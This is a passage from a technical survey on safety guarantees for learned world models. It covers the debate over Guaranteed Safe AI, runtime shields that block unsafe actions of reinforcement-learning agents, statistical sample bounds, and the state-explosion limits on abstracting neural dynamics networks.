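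"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, and a causal model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3. An ordinary neural dynamics model therefore starts at level 1. Extracting readable rules from it could help it move up, but proving that the rules match the network would not be enough. Experts would also have to compare the rules with what they know about the environment.

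Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, not physical systems. In one of his examples, engineers formally verified that the Perseverance Mars lander's software was free of certain internal faults, but this proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%. He also doubts that anyone can measure the starting conditions of a complex system well enough, or confirm that a physical machine matches the one a proof describes.

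In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that when you prove a property relative to a world model, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time examining specific threats directly.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, accepts in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the guarantees concern a model, but argues that the model only has to be sound, not exact. A model that predicts a temperature below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the exact temperature. The same argument weakens Dickson's objection about starting conditions, since a sound abstraction can start from a whole cell and only requires a guarantee that the real system starts inside it. Dickson also claims that supporters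 expect to guarantee failure rates of 0%. Agustín Martínez Suñé answers that the specification may include probabilities of harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues' definition does allow a probability bound.

But soundness is itself a claim about the world, as one of Ammann's examples shows. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years. Ammann responds that it is enough to check whether any of the virus's proteins could let it enter a human cell, a test cautious enough to also rule out some useful gene therapies. This check is much easier to compute, but passing it shows only that the virus can't infect people, and only if biologists know all the ways into a cell. Dickson had already mentioned another route to harm, using gene-editing tools to insert a dangerous DNA sequence directly.

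Ammann also suggests verifying a system for only a few steps at a time and monitoring whether reality departs from the model. Frequent checks stop position errors from building up, because each check starts from a fresh observation, but they don't remove the risk of an event that the model leaves out. If that risk is 0.001 per step, it reaches 0.095 after 100 steps however often the verifier runs, and the crash may be the first sign of a departure from the model. In a comment on the reply, Hatfield-Dodds supports monitoring but says it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That is too strong, since monitoring can test the premises of a conditional guarantee.

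Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. This doesn't follow directly. A system can succeed by correcting its plan as it goes, without predicting far ahead, and its model may be accurate only where its plans need it. Even if the model were accurate, people might not be able to audit it.

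The critics are right that no proof removes the need for evidence about the environment, and nobody in this exchange seriously disputes it. The disagreement is about whether anyone can obtain bounds that are both valid and tight enough to be useful. Ammann expects such bounds for well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. Hatfield-Dodds considers the claim "risible" and wants to see a demonstration. Ammann's example of a successful learned abstraction is a table-tennis robot trained in a simulator that uses three extra springs to represent the contact between ball and rubber. Ammann acknowledges that this abstraction has no certified error bound.

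They also disagree about whether AI can help build the models. Dickson expects major help only from superintelligent systems, which would come too late. ARIA (2025), the British research agency that funds Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI programme, was more optimistic. It cancelled plans for a dedicated machine-learning team because it expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon anyway. The programme had intended to demonstrate quantitative safety guarantees in physical applications, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists cybersecurity as the main focus of that work. Software is a more favourable case because the verifier can work on the code that will actually run, although the hardware can still fail, as with the Mars lander.

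## Runtime shields built from learned dynamics

Unlike a model checker, which tests a policy beforehand, a shield works while the policy runs. It uses a model of the dynamics to predict which actions are too dangerous, and blocks or replaces them. The policy can then be a large, unverified network, because safety depends on the shield and its model.

### Shields from a finite model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) treats safety as a game between the agent and its environment, which includes everything outside the agent's control. At each step the environment makes a move, and then the agent picks an action. The agent wins if it never enters an unsafe state. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can win whatever the environment does, and the shield blocks every action that could lead out of it.

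The usual way to compute this region is to start with all safe states and remove any where the environment can act so that no action keeps the agent in the set. Each removal shrinks the set and can cause other states to fail the same test, so the program repeats the test until it finds no more states to remove.

Suppose a car is driving towards a cliff at 0, 1, 2 or 3 metres per step. Each action changes the speed by at most 1, and the car then moves forward at its new speed. The first pass removes the states where even braking takes the car over the edge: speed 2 or 3 at the edge, and speed 3 with 1 metre left. The second pass removes speed 3 with 2 metres left, because braking from there leads to speed 2 at the edge. The third pass removes nothing. The shield blocks "accelerate" at speed 2 with 5 metres left, because the car would then be at speed 3 with 2 metres left and could no longer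 stop in time.

Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before the agent, where it supplies a list of safe actions, or after it, where it replaces unsafe ones. The shield guarantees safety at every step, including during training, if the finite model covers everything the environment can do. A sound abstraction of a dynamics network covers everything the network can do, but may not cover everything the environment can do.

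The game is too strict when failures can happen by chance. If the car's brakes might fail at any step, the environment can make them fail every time, so the winning region contains only states where the car is stationary, and the shield never lets it move.

### Blocking actions by probability

A probabilistic shield works on an MDP instead. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, define an action's safety value as the largest possible probability of staying safe for the next $h$ steps after taking it. The shield blocks action $a$ in state $s$ if

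$$\mathrm{val}(s, a) < \lambda \max_{b}\, \mathrm{val}(s, b)$$

where $\lambda$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. The safest action always passes this test, so the agent always has something to do. But if the safest action in some state has a value of 0.5, the shield allows it along with anything nearly as bad. An absolute limit on the probability of failure would block every action there, and the designer would have to specify what happens next.

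The safety value also assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. Suppose every state offers a perfectly safe action and a faster one that fails with probability 0.04. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the shield allows the faster action because its safety value is 0.96. An agent that always chooses it has a 1.7% chance of surviving 100 steps.

### Learning the finite model from traces

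Tappler and colleagues learn the MDP from the agent's recorded runs instead of assuming that it is known. A user-supplied function first reduces each state to the facts that matter for safety. The learning algorithm then arranges the runs in a tree, merges nodes whose recorded futures don't differ significantly, and turns the counts on the branches into probabilities. A model checker computes the safety values in the resulting MDP, the agent explores with the new shield, and the program repeats the process with the additional runs.

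The initial model has a single state and its shield allows every action, so the first violations are unavoidable. Tappler and colleagues report that in slippery grid worlds, later shields prevented many violations as the learned models improved. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) also learns automata for shields at runtime but, according to Tappler and colleagues, assumes a deterministic environment.

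The safety values are exact for the learned MDP, but the MDP may be wrong. If a move leads into danger with probability 0.1, there is a 35% chance that it never does so in ten tries, and the move may then look safe in the model. An overestimate of the risk can last longer. If the first few tries happen to go badly, the shield blocks the move, and the agent collects no more data to correct the estimate unless the algorithm merges that state with a similar one.

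One could apply the same procedure to runs simulated by a world model to produce a finite shield for the network. The shield would be subject to the sampling errors already described for fitted abstractions.

### Latent shielding

Latent shielding works directly in the learned world model, without a finite model. In the method of He and colleagues, the shield simulates the proposed action from the current latent state, then lets the policy continue for a few steps with a little noise added to its actions. It repeats this several times and checks every simulated state with the learned violation predictor. If the share of runs with a violation exceeds a threshold, the shield tries other actions until one passes. If none does, the agent takes a random action.

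The settings listed for their driving task are ten runs and a threshold of 0.15, so two runs with a violation are enough to block an action. An action that leads to a violation in 30% of the model's futures is still allowed about 15% of the time, because ten runs are a small sample.

In the driving task, a car should stop as close to a cliff as possible, but at each step its controls may stick and repeat the previous action. He et al. compared the latent shield with an earlier method that looks ahead using the simulator's own program.

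| Chance that controls stick | Shield | Violations in training | Violations per test episode | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | 90 | 0 | 10.76 |
| 0.1 | latent | 58 | 0 | 8.57 |
| 0.1 | true simulator | 24 | 0 | 10.50 |
| 0.5 | none | 158 | 0.54 | 6.63 |
| 0.5 | latent | 92 | 0.18 | 8.10 |
| 0.5 | true simulator | 80 | 0.22 | 7.10 |

The latent shield reduced violations during training in both versions. After training, it made no difference to safety in the easier version, where even the unshielded agent never fell. The test differences in the harder version are uncertain because results varied widely. In the grid worlds described earlier, looking ahead with the true simulator prevented every violation, whereas the latent shield only reduced violations, partly because its violation predictor needs examples of unsafe states.

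### Approximate model-based shielding

In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023), the random action is replaced by a trained backup policy whose only aim is to avoid violations. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) develops the method further under the name AMBS. At every real step, the program does the following:

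1. It plays the proposed action in the world model and lets the ordinary task policy continue for $H$ steps. It repeats this $m$ times.
2. It adds up the predicted cost of violations in each run, with later costs discounted, and counts the run as safe if the total is below a limit.
3. If the share of safe runs is at least $1 - \Delta + \varepsilon$, the proposed action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

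Here $\Delta$ is the permitted probability of failure and $\varepsilon$ is a margin for estimation error. In the Atari experiments, $m = 512$, $\Delta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.09$, so at least 99% of the runs must be safe. Six unsafe runs out of 512 are enough to switch control to the backup policy. The margin makes the shield less likely to miss an unacceptable risk but causes more false alarms. For example, a policy that fails in 5% of futures is within the 10% limit, but the shield will nearly always override it.

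Latent shielding and AMBS sample runs from the network instead of extracting a finite model. Each check covers one latent state and one policy, and does not produce a set of states and transitions that a model checker could examine.

### How many runs are enough?

If the simulated dynamics were exactly right, Hoeffding's inequality would give the number of runs needed to estimate the probability of failure within $\varepsilon$, with confidence $1-\delta$:

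$$m \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

An error of 0.05 at 99% confidence takes 1,060 runs. With a learned model, Goodall and Belardinelli reserve half of the permitted error for the model and half for sampling, which multiplies the number of runs by four:

$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

The same accuracy now takes 4,239 runs. By this formula, the 512 runs used in Atari give only about 75% confidence, even with the wide margin of 0.09.

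The model's error must also stay within its half of $\varepsilon$. The second 2023 paper requires a total variation distance of at most $\varepsilon/n$ at every state, where $n$ is the number of steps ahead, but this bound is too loose by a factor of two. With $\varepsilon = 0.09$ and $n = 30$, the permitted distance is 0.003. If the environment fails with probability 0.003 at each step and the model never fails, their failure probabilities after 30 steps differ by 0.086, almost twice the 0.045 reserved for the model.

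*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) corrects this by requiring a KL divergence of at most $\varepsilon^2/(2n^2)$ at every state, which keeps the total variation distance within $\varepsilon/(2n)$. For the Atari settings, the limit on the divergence is 0.0000045. Training reduces a related divergence, between the latent states that the world model predicts and those it computes after receiving the next image. However, the world model, DreamerV3, uses "free bits", a rule that stops penalising this divergence once it is small enough, so nothing in training pushes it down to the limit.

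Goodall and Belardinelli call their assumption "quite strong", and satisfying it takes a lot of data even in small environments. For a grid world with four actions and four possible next squares, their formula for learning by counting requires about 186 million tries of every action in every state if the shield looks 30 steps ahead with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 99% confidence. Fewer tries might be enough in practice, but the theorem's guarantee wouldn't apply.

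### Results in Atari and Safety Gym

Goodall and Belardinelli trained agents on five Atari games for 10 million steps each. They compared AMBS with the same kind of world-model agent without a shield, and with a version that penalises violations during training but doesn't block actions.

| Game | Violations: no shield | Violations: penalty only | Violations: AMBS | Best score: no shield | Best score: AMBS |
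|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

AMBS had fewer violations than both alternatives in every game, with reductions from 21% to 97% compared with no shield. Its scores were no lower, probably because avoiding damage also helps an agent win these games. But each game had only one run and the scores are the best single episodes, so the large improvement in Seaquest could be partly luck. In Enduro, a racing game, AMBS still averaged one violation every 76 steps, and Rainbow, an older agent with no world model or safety labels, had fewer (108,000).

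Safety Gym is a harder test because the fastest route to a goal often passes through a hazard. The shield and the task policy can then fight for control, with the policy steering into the hazard and the shield braking, so that the robot gets nowhere. The 2024 version of AMBS therefore also trains the task policy to avoid violations. These are averages over five runs for the simplest version:

| Task | Violations: penalty only | Violations: AMBS with penalty | Reward: penalty only | Reward: AMBS with penalty |
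|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 24,996 | 9,354 | 19.15 | 17.32 |
| PointGoal2 | 52,157 | 29,720 | 15.78 | 10.64 |
| CarGoal1 | 28,639 | 11,423 | 11.23 | 8.87 |

Violations fell by 43% to 63%, and reward fell by 10% to 33%. In a longer run of 10 million frames on PointGoal1, the simple penalty became unstable. Two alternatives that also reduce the influence of unsafe behaviour on the policy's training were more stable and reached rewards of 19.45 and 18.66, compared with 19.74 for the penalty alone.

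### Seeing far enough ahead

A shield that simulates a fixed number of steps can approve an action after which disaster is certain, if the disaster happens after the last simulated step. In the cliff example, accelerating at speed 2 with 5 metres left leads over the edge on the third step, so a two-step check allows it. The first 2023 paper from Goodall and Belardinelli illustrates this with a robot that steps onto a conveyor belt because the vat of acid at the other end is beyond its two-square look-ahead.

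Simulating further takes more computation and lets the world model's errors accumulate. AMBS instead simulates 15 steps in Atari and uses a safety critic, a network trained to predict the discounted cost of later violations, to extend the check to 30 steps. But the critic predicts an average, and step 2 of the algorithm compares it with a limit meant for individual violations. Suppose every simulated run ends in a state where half the futures crash immediately. With a discount factor of 0.99, a perfect critic predicts half the cost of a crash, but the limit is about 75% of the full cost. The algorithm therefore counts every run as safe and estimates the probability of failure as zero instead of 0.5.

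Latent reachability filters, such as the one in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, have no fixed horizon. They learn a value function $V$ that approximately satisfies

$$V(z) = \min\{\,\ell(z),\; \max_a V(f(z,a))\,\}$$

where $f$ is the latent transition and $\ell(z)$ is the failure classifier's score, negative for unsafe states. $V(z)$ is the lowest score the system will reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on. The states with $V(z) \ge 0$ are the continuous counterpart of the winning region, and the filter overrides actions that lead out of them. In the cliff example, speed 3 with 2 metres left has a positive score but a negative value.

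Training approximates the winning region with a neural network instead of computing it exactly, so $V$ can be wrong even when the world model and the classifier are right. Kim and colleagues used filters of this kind in the robot experiments described earlier. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* also treats latent states as failures if the world model is too uncertain about them.

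### Delay, dead ends and early training

A precomputed shield only looks up the current state. Looking ahead with a simulator can require trying every sequence of actions, and an Atari game with 18 actions has nearly 1.9 million sequences of length five. AMBS needs 7,680 latent transitions per real step in the Atari experiments, or about 64,000 with the 4,239 runs from the sample bound. A graphics processor can simulate the runs in parallel, but it must compute each run's 15 steps in sequence. A reachability filter needs only a few network evaluations because most of its computation happens during training.

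Every shield also needs a safe action or policy to switch to. In the original method, an agent inside the winning region always has a safe action if the model is sound. AMBS does not guarantee this because it checks the task policy but not the backup policy. AMBS may switch when the car is already too close to the cliff, or before the backup policy has learned to brake. Goodall and Belardinelli note that a designer can supply a backup by hand when a safe response, such as braking, is obvious.

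A learned shield can do harm early in training. If the violation predictor starts out labelling every state unsafe, the shield prevents the exploration that would correct the predictor. He and colleagues therefore leave the shield off at first. In the grid world, they use it in every third episode after the first 10, every second episode after 20, and every episode after 30. Agents trained this way earned consistently more reward over their first 100 episodes than agents shielded from the start, but they had no protection in the earliest episodes. Pretraining on existing recordings could reduce the number of real violations if the recordings contain enough failures.

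### Guarantees for the model and for the environment

| Shield | Guarantee for the model | What the environment must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| safety game on a finite model | no violation, ever | the model allows everything the environment can do |
| probabilistic shield on a known MDP | exact safety value for each action | the MDP's probabilities are correct |
| MDP learned from traces | exact safety value in the learned MDP | the learned MDP is accurate |
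| latent shielding | none beyond a small-sample estimate | the world model is accurate |
| AMBS, without critics | estimated failure probability within a margin, at a stated confidence | the one-step divergence is below the limit at every state |
| latent reachability filter | none unless someone verifies the learned value function | the world model is accurate |

Every row also requires correct safety labels. Only the first row rules out violations altogether. None of the methods that learn their model from data establishes that the environment meets its condition.

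The stated confidence for AMBS, like that for the PAC tests of extracted automata, applies only to a single check. Each new check also allows the same risk again, so the total risk can grow as the agent continues. A policy that always has exactly a 10% chance of failing within the next 30 steps passes a perfect check with $\Delta = 0.1$ every time, but has about a 97% chance of failing within 1,000 steps.

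## State explosion and the largest systems abstracted so far

Most of the finite models described so far have fewer than 30,000 states. Dividing each of $n$ dimensions into $k$ intervals gives $k^n$ cells, so each added dimension multiplies the number of cells by $k$. Researchers call this state explosion.

| Latent state | Division | Abstract states |
|---|---|---|
| 5 continuous dimensions | ten intervals each | 100,000 |
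| 26 continuous dimensions | ten intervals each | $10^{26}$ |
| 16 binary features | none needed | 65,536 |
| 100 binary features | none needed | about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ |
| 32 categorical variables with 32 values each | none needed | about $1.5 \times 10^{48}$ |

A program that processed a billion cells per second would take about three billion years to get through $10^{26}$ of them. The last row shows a common size for world models in the Dreamer family, such as DreamerV3. These models also carry a recurrent vector of real numbers, which would need its own cells.

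### Codes that never occur

Most of these codes may be unreachable. For example, if a robot is always on one of ten squares and each square has its own bit, only ten of the 1,024 bit combinations ever occur. A trained encoder may also use only a small fraction of its codes.

Sampling can't prove this. A billion steps visit at most a billion codes, which is less than one in $10^{39}$ of the codes in the last row, and an unvisited code may be either impossible or merely rare. Peper, Kapadia and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems*, face the same problem with transitions. They draw states uniformly, record which cell leads to which, and bound the missing mass $M$, the total probability of all transitions not yet seen. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

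$$M \le \frac{c_1 + 4.561\,\sqrt{N \ln(3/\delta)}}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of samples and $c_1$ is the number of transitions seen exactly once.

In one of their examples, a vehicle with two position coordinates and a heading has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. With 60 intervals per dimension, or 216,000 cells, bringing the bound below 0.01 at 99% confidence took 19.3 million samples. The formula implies that about 145,000 transitions had still appeared only once.

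Peper and colleagues conclude that such an abstraction contains every transition with a probability of at least 0.01. That holds here but guarantees no particular transition, because a sample lands in any given cell with probability 1/216,000, so no transition has a probability close to 0.01. The missing 1% equals the probability of 2,160 whole cells and could include many of the moves into the obstacle. Lowering the bound to the probability of a single cell would take at least 5.5 trillion samples.

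A program can prove that codes are unreachable by starting from the initial states and repeatedly adding every possible successor. If its bounds on the successors are sound, the system can't reach any code the program leaves out. But if the bounds are loose, the program also includes many codes that the system can't reach.

Stochastic world models complicate this further because they usually compute the probability of each value with a softmax function, which never returns exactly zero, so every code is technically reachable in one step. The program would have to drop the improbable codes and account for the error. If it drops at most 0.0001 of the probability at each step, the probability of any event within 100 steps changes by at most 0.01. However, it must prove the per-step limit for every code it keeps, not just for those in a recording.

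### Four costs

The size of an abstraction depends on its transitions as well as its states. In *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment*, Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2023) point out that the number of transitions grows, in the worst case, with the square of the number of states. Even without noise, the number of transitions per cell grows with the dimension. If a cell's set of successors crosses one cell boundary in each of $n$ dimensions, it touches $2^n$ cells, which is 4 in two dimensions, 8 in three and about 67 million in 26. Peper and colleagues measured similar averages, with 3.3 to 4.6 successors per cell in two dimensions and 6.7 to 9.6 in three.

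The third computational burden is bounding the network's output over each cell, once per action. Smaller cells require more of these calculations, but *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) observes that many verification tools run faster on narrower input ranges, so many small regions may take no longer than a few large ones. Tighter shapes can take longer to compute, however. For the 216,000-cell vehicle, enclosing every set of successors in its own box took 9 seconds in total, while using polytopes, which can have slanted sides, took 162 seconds. In $n$ dimensions, each polytope has up to $2^n$ corners, so a single cell could need 67 million of them in 26 dimensions.

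The check itself is the fourth source of computation, and often a small one. It took about 8 seconds for the same vehicle. Its running time is polynomial in the number of states, and some models can be stored so compactly that the number of states hardly matters. Peper and colleagues cite a 1992 paper by Burch, Clarke and colleagues whose title includes "$10^{20}$ states and beyond". This compact storage uses decision diagrams, which share repeated parts of the model, and it is less useful for continuous dynamics. According to Majumdar and colleagues, it works for systems with few dimensions, but recent tools no longer use it because it is slow.

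Even a large grid can also leave most of the cells that satisfy a property unverified. Peper and colleagues verified 93% to 94% of these cells for one two-dimensional system and 84% to 90% for another, using 10,000 cells for each. For the three-dimensional vehicle, they used over twenty times as many cells but verified only 22% to 27%. The vehicle's grid had fewer intervals per dimension, so its cells were coarser relative to the whole space, though the systems also differ in other ways.

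### The largest cases

The table lists large or representative cases for each method. The times come from different computers, so only big differences between them mean much.

| Work | System | Network | State dimensions | Symbols or actions | Abstract states | Time | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss and colleagues, 2018 | network imitating a random automaton | GRU, 500 units per layer | | 3 | 10 | | tests only |
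| Adriaensen and Maene, 2024 | agent in a row of three squares | one-layer transformer | | 2 | 3 | 0.2 seconds | tests only |
| Delgrange and colleagues, 2023 | LunarLander | | | | 16,384 | | average error bound, too loose to be useful |
| Adams and colleagues, 2022 | learned dynamics | 5 layers of 100 units | 5 | 3 | about 15,000 | 2 hours | sound |
| Reed and colleagues, 2025 | robot with distance sensors | | 26, encoded as 2 | | | 1.7 hours | sound with stated confidence, under assumptions about the dynamics |
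| Majumdar and colleagues, 2023 | car with known equations | none | 5 | 49 | about 627,000 | 56 hours | sound relative to an abstraction built from samples |
| Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025 | vehicle with known equations | none | 3 | | 27,001 | 24 minutes | sound |
| Peper and colleagues, 2026 | vehicle with known equations | none | 3 | 1 | 216,000 | 17 seconds | sound |

Among the works covered here, the largest sound grid for a trained dynamics network is still the five-dimensional one from 2022. The 216,000-cell vehicle has the most cells of any case from 2025 and 2026, in both the sound and sample-based versions, but its equations are known. Known equations are easier to bound than a trained network, so these larger grids don't show that a network of the same dimension would be feasible to abstract.

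### Video and transformer world models

Large video models have no compact latent state to divide. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) describes their state as the whole sequence of past observations, to which the model appends each frame it predicts. Because the sequence keeps growing, the same state never recurs, and an automaton can have loops only if someone decides which histories to treat as equivalent. Limiting the history to a fixed number of frames makes the number of states finite but still far too large to enumerate, since a single colour frame of 256 × 256 pixels has about $10^{473{,}000}$ possible values.

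A literature search in October 2026, covering papers since June 2025, found no finite, checkable model extracted from a large video or transformer world model. It was a single search, so it may have missed one.

The closest result for video was *StateCraft* (2026), which adds a graph of abstract states to a video model that simulates navigation between folders on a computer. A language model predicts how the graph changes, and the video model uses the graph to generate the next frame. On unseen navigation sequences, the language model correctly predicted 86% of the nodes and 96% of the transitions. Because the graph comes from the language model, checking it would not check the video model. The system also includes small classifiers that use the video model's activations to detect whether the state has changed and how. This is closer to extraction, but the classifiers distinguish only five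 types of transition, which is far from a complete automaton.

The closest result for transformers was *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025), which applies PCTL, a probabilistic temporal logic, to generated text rather than to a model of an environment.

### Intrinsic dimension

The number of sensor readings matters less than the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent quantities that determine those readings. Reed and colleagues' 26-dimensional robot has an intrinsic dimension of two because its position determines its sensor readings.

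For example, a straight line through a 26-dimensional grid with ten intervals per dimension crosses at most nine internal boundaries in each dimension, so it touches at most 26 × 9 + 1 = 235 of the $10^{26}$ cells. Halving the cell width roughly doubles that number, but multiplies the total number of cells by 67 million. For a two-dimensional surface, halving the width roughly quadruples the number of cells it touches.

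A program benefits from this only if it can keep its calculations close to the surface. A box around the next states in all 26 dimensions includes many points off the surface, and each one may add cells that the system never enters. An encoder avoids this problem by building the cells in two dimensions, but merging states widens the set of successors, as described earlier. The encoder also has to cover every state that the system can enter, including those that follow a fault, such as a failed sensor whose readings no longer depend only on the robot's position.

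For systems that use cameras, *Bridging Dimensions* (2023) describes how to run verification in a few physical coordinates. A generative network turns each physical state into a camera image, and the verifier treats that network as part of the system. The result is only as accurate as the generated images.

Compressing the input can't remove variables that are independent. An image from a car's camera on a fixed, empty track may have a million pixels, but the car's position and heading determine all of them. Each pedestrian adds two coordinates for position and two for velocity, so at ten intervals per dimension, one pedestrian multiplies the number of cells by 10,000 and five multiply it by $10^{20}$.

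### Smaller cells, fewer actions and separate parts

Adaptive cells gave a fivefold saving in Adams and colleagues' car example, which is less than the tenfold increase from one extra dimension. Refinement can also take more time than it saves. Peper and colleagues started with 400 cells for a car that has to climb a hill, and refined them to about 6,500. This took 77 minutes and verified 43% of the cells that satisfy the property. A uniform grid of 10,000 cells took 0.2 seconds to build and verified 84%. The comparison is a little unfair to refinement, because refinement adds small cells in the most difficult places and each counts as much as a large one. But the gap is so wide that a finer uniform grid seems worth trying first in two dimensions.

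Another option is to leave out actions. *NNSynth* (2021) trains a neural network to suggest a control input for each cell, and computes transitions only for inputs close to the suggestion. The resulting model can be used to prove that a controller using those inputs is safe. It doesn't cover policies that choose other inputs, so it can't serve as a general model of the dynamics.

A compositional approach divides the system into parts and checks each with its own abstraction. If two vehicles have three coordinates each and every dimension is split into ten intervals, a joint model has a million cells, while two separate models have 2,000 in total. Each separate model needs an assumption about the other vehicle, such as "it stays in its lane". If both vehicles start in their lanes, and each stays there for one more step whenever both have done so until now, then by induction both always stay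 in their lanes.

This works only if a short assumption can describe how the parts affect each other. If the vehicles share a lane and avoid collisions by reacting to each other's speed, the assumption has to include the speeds, and the separate models start to become one joint model again. Most world models are also hard to divide, because each coordinate of the next latent state depends on every coordinate of the current one. Networks that represent objects separately, like the graph networks for particles, would be easier to divide.

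Lu and colleagues, who certify individual transitions of an agent's world model, argue that success in a long task often depends on a few bottlenecks, such as logging in to a website. Certifying those few can support a claim that the agent will reach its goal, but not that it will never fail, since any uncertified transition could lead to failure.

### Compressing the abstraction

If an abstraction is small enough to compute but too large for memory, a neural network can store it. Majumdar and colleagues did this for a five-dimensional car model whose abstraction has 30.7 million pairs of cell and control input. Storing the transitions directly takes 364 gigabytes, and their machines had 100 gigabytes of memory.

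A small network learns to predict, for each pair, a box that contains the possible next states. The network makes errors, but the list of pairs is finite, so a program can run the network on every pair and record the largest error in each coordinate. Widening every predicted box by that error guarantees that it contains the original box. This network and a second one for finding predecessors together take up 488 kilobytes.

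The wider boxes add transitions absent from the original abstraction. The compressed version scored 0.53 for the forward dynamics on the paper's measure of mismatch between the two graphs, while a more precise version scored 0.00003 and took 33 megabytes. Both remain sound relative to the original abstraction, which Majumdar and colleagues built from sampled runs with a stated confidence.

The same idea can reduce the size of a finished controller. One controller table for a finer grid took 47 gigabytes. A network and a short list of exceptions replaced it and took only 1.5 megabytes, a size that would also suit a shield on a small onboard computer. The network chose an invalid input in 0.45% of the states, and the list supplies a valid one for each.

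Compression saves memory but doesn't reduce the work of computing the transitions. Computing them for the 30.7 million pairs took about 50 hours, and finding the controller took another five. A model with $10^{26}$ cells would be infeasible to compute, however small the final network was.

### Methods without a finite model

Statistical checking runs simulations and counts failures. Hoeffding's inequality requires 1,060 runs for an error of 0.05 at 99% confidence, whether the latent state has two dimensions or $10^{48}$ codes, because the number of states doesn't appear in the formula. But the estimate applies to only one policy and one distribution of starting states, and an error of 0.05 is too large to be useful for a failure that should happen once in a million runs.

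Sampling can also remove loops from an existing abstraction. Peper and colleagues simulate 469 runs of up to 50 steps from a cell, and delete its transition to itself if every run leaves. For the sample-based abstraction of the three-dimensional vehicle, this raised the share of truly safe cells they could verify from 24% to 63%. The share doesn't count unsafe cells that the checker wrongly accepts, an error that deleting a real loop can cause.

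DeepReach, also described in *Bridging Dimensions*, represents a safety problem's value function as a neural network and can handle systems with tens of dimensions. The learned function still has to be shown to be correct, as with the latent reachability filters used as shields.

Proof certificates can cover every state without the grid. The ReLU example needed only a distance that halves at each step, and the same argument works for a 26-dimensional network that has such a distance. To find less obvious certificates, Abate trains a neural network, uses a solver to search the whole region for violations, and adds them to the training data.

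The amount of computation now depends on the size of the networks. A network with 500 ReLU units has up to $2^{500}$ combinations of active and inactive units, and in the worst case a solver has to consider exponentially many. *Neural Abstractions* (2023) uses a similar solver to certify simplified versions of a system's dynamics. Certification was the slowest step and limited both the number of dimensions and the size of the networks.

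Each certificate also proves only one kind of property. Proving that a system settles at a fixed point requires a function that decreases as the system approaches that point, while proving that it avoids a region requires a function that meets other conditions. A finite model, once built, can be checked for many properties. If training finds no certificate, the property may still be true.

Gracia and Lahijanian argue that for stochastic systems, barrier certificates give looser results than abstractions and often cover only a limited number of steps. Abate cites newer certificates that cover unlimited time, but agrees that the field needs methods that scale better. One proposal he describes, from Rickard and colleagues (2025), drops the solver and derives a PAC guarantee from the training samples. This scales further, but gives a statistical claim about the sampled distribution instead of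 a proof about every state.
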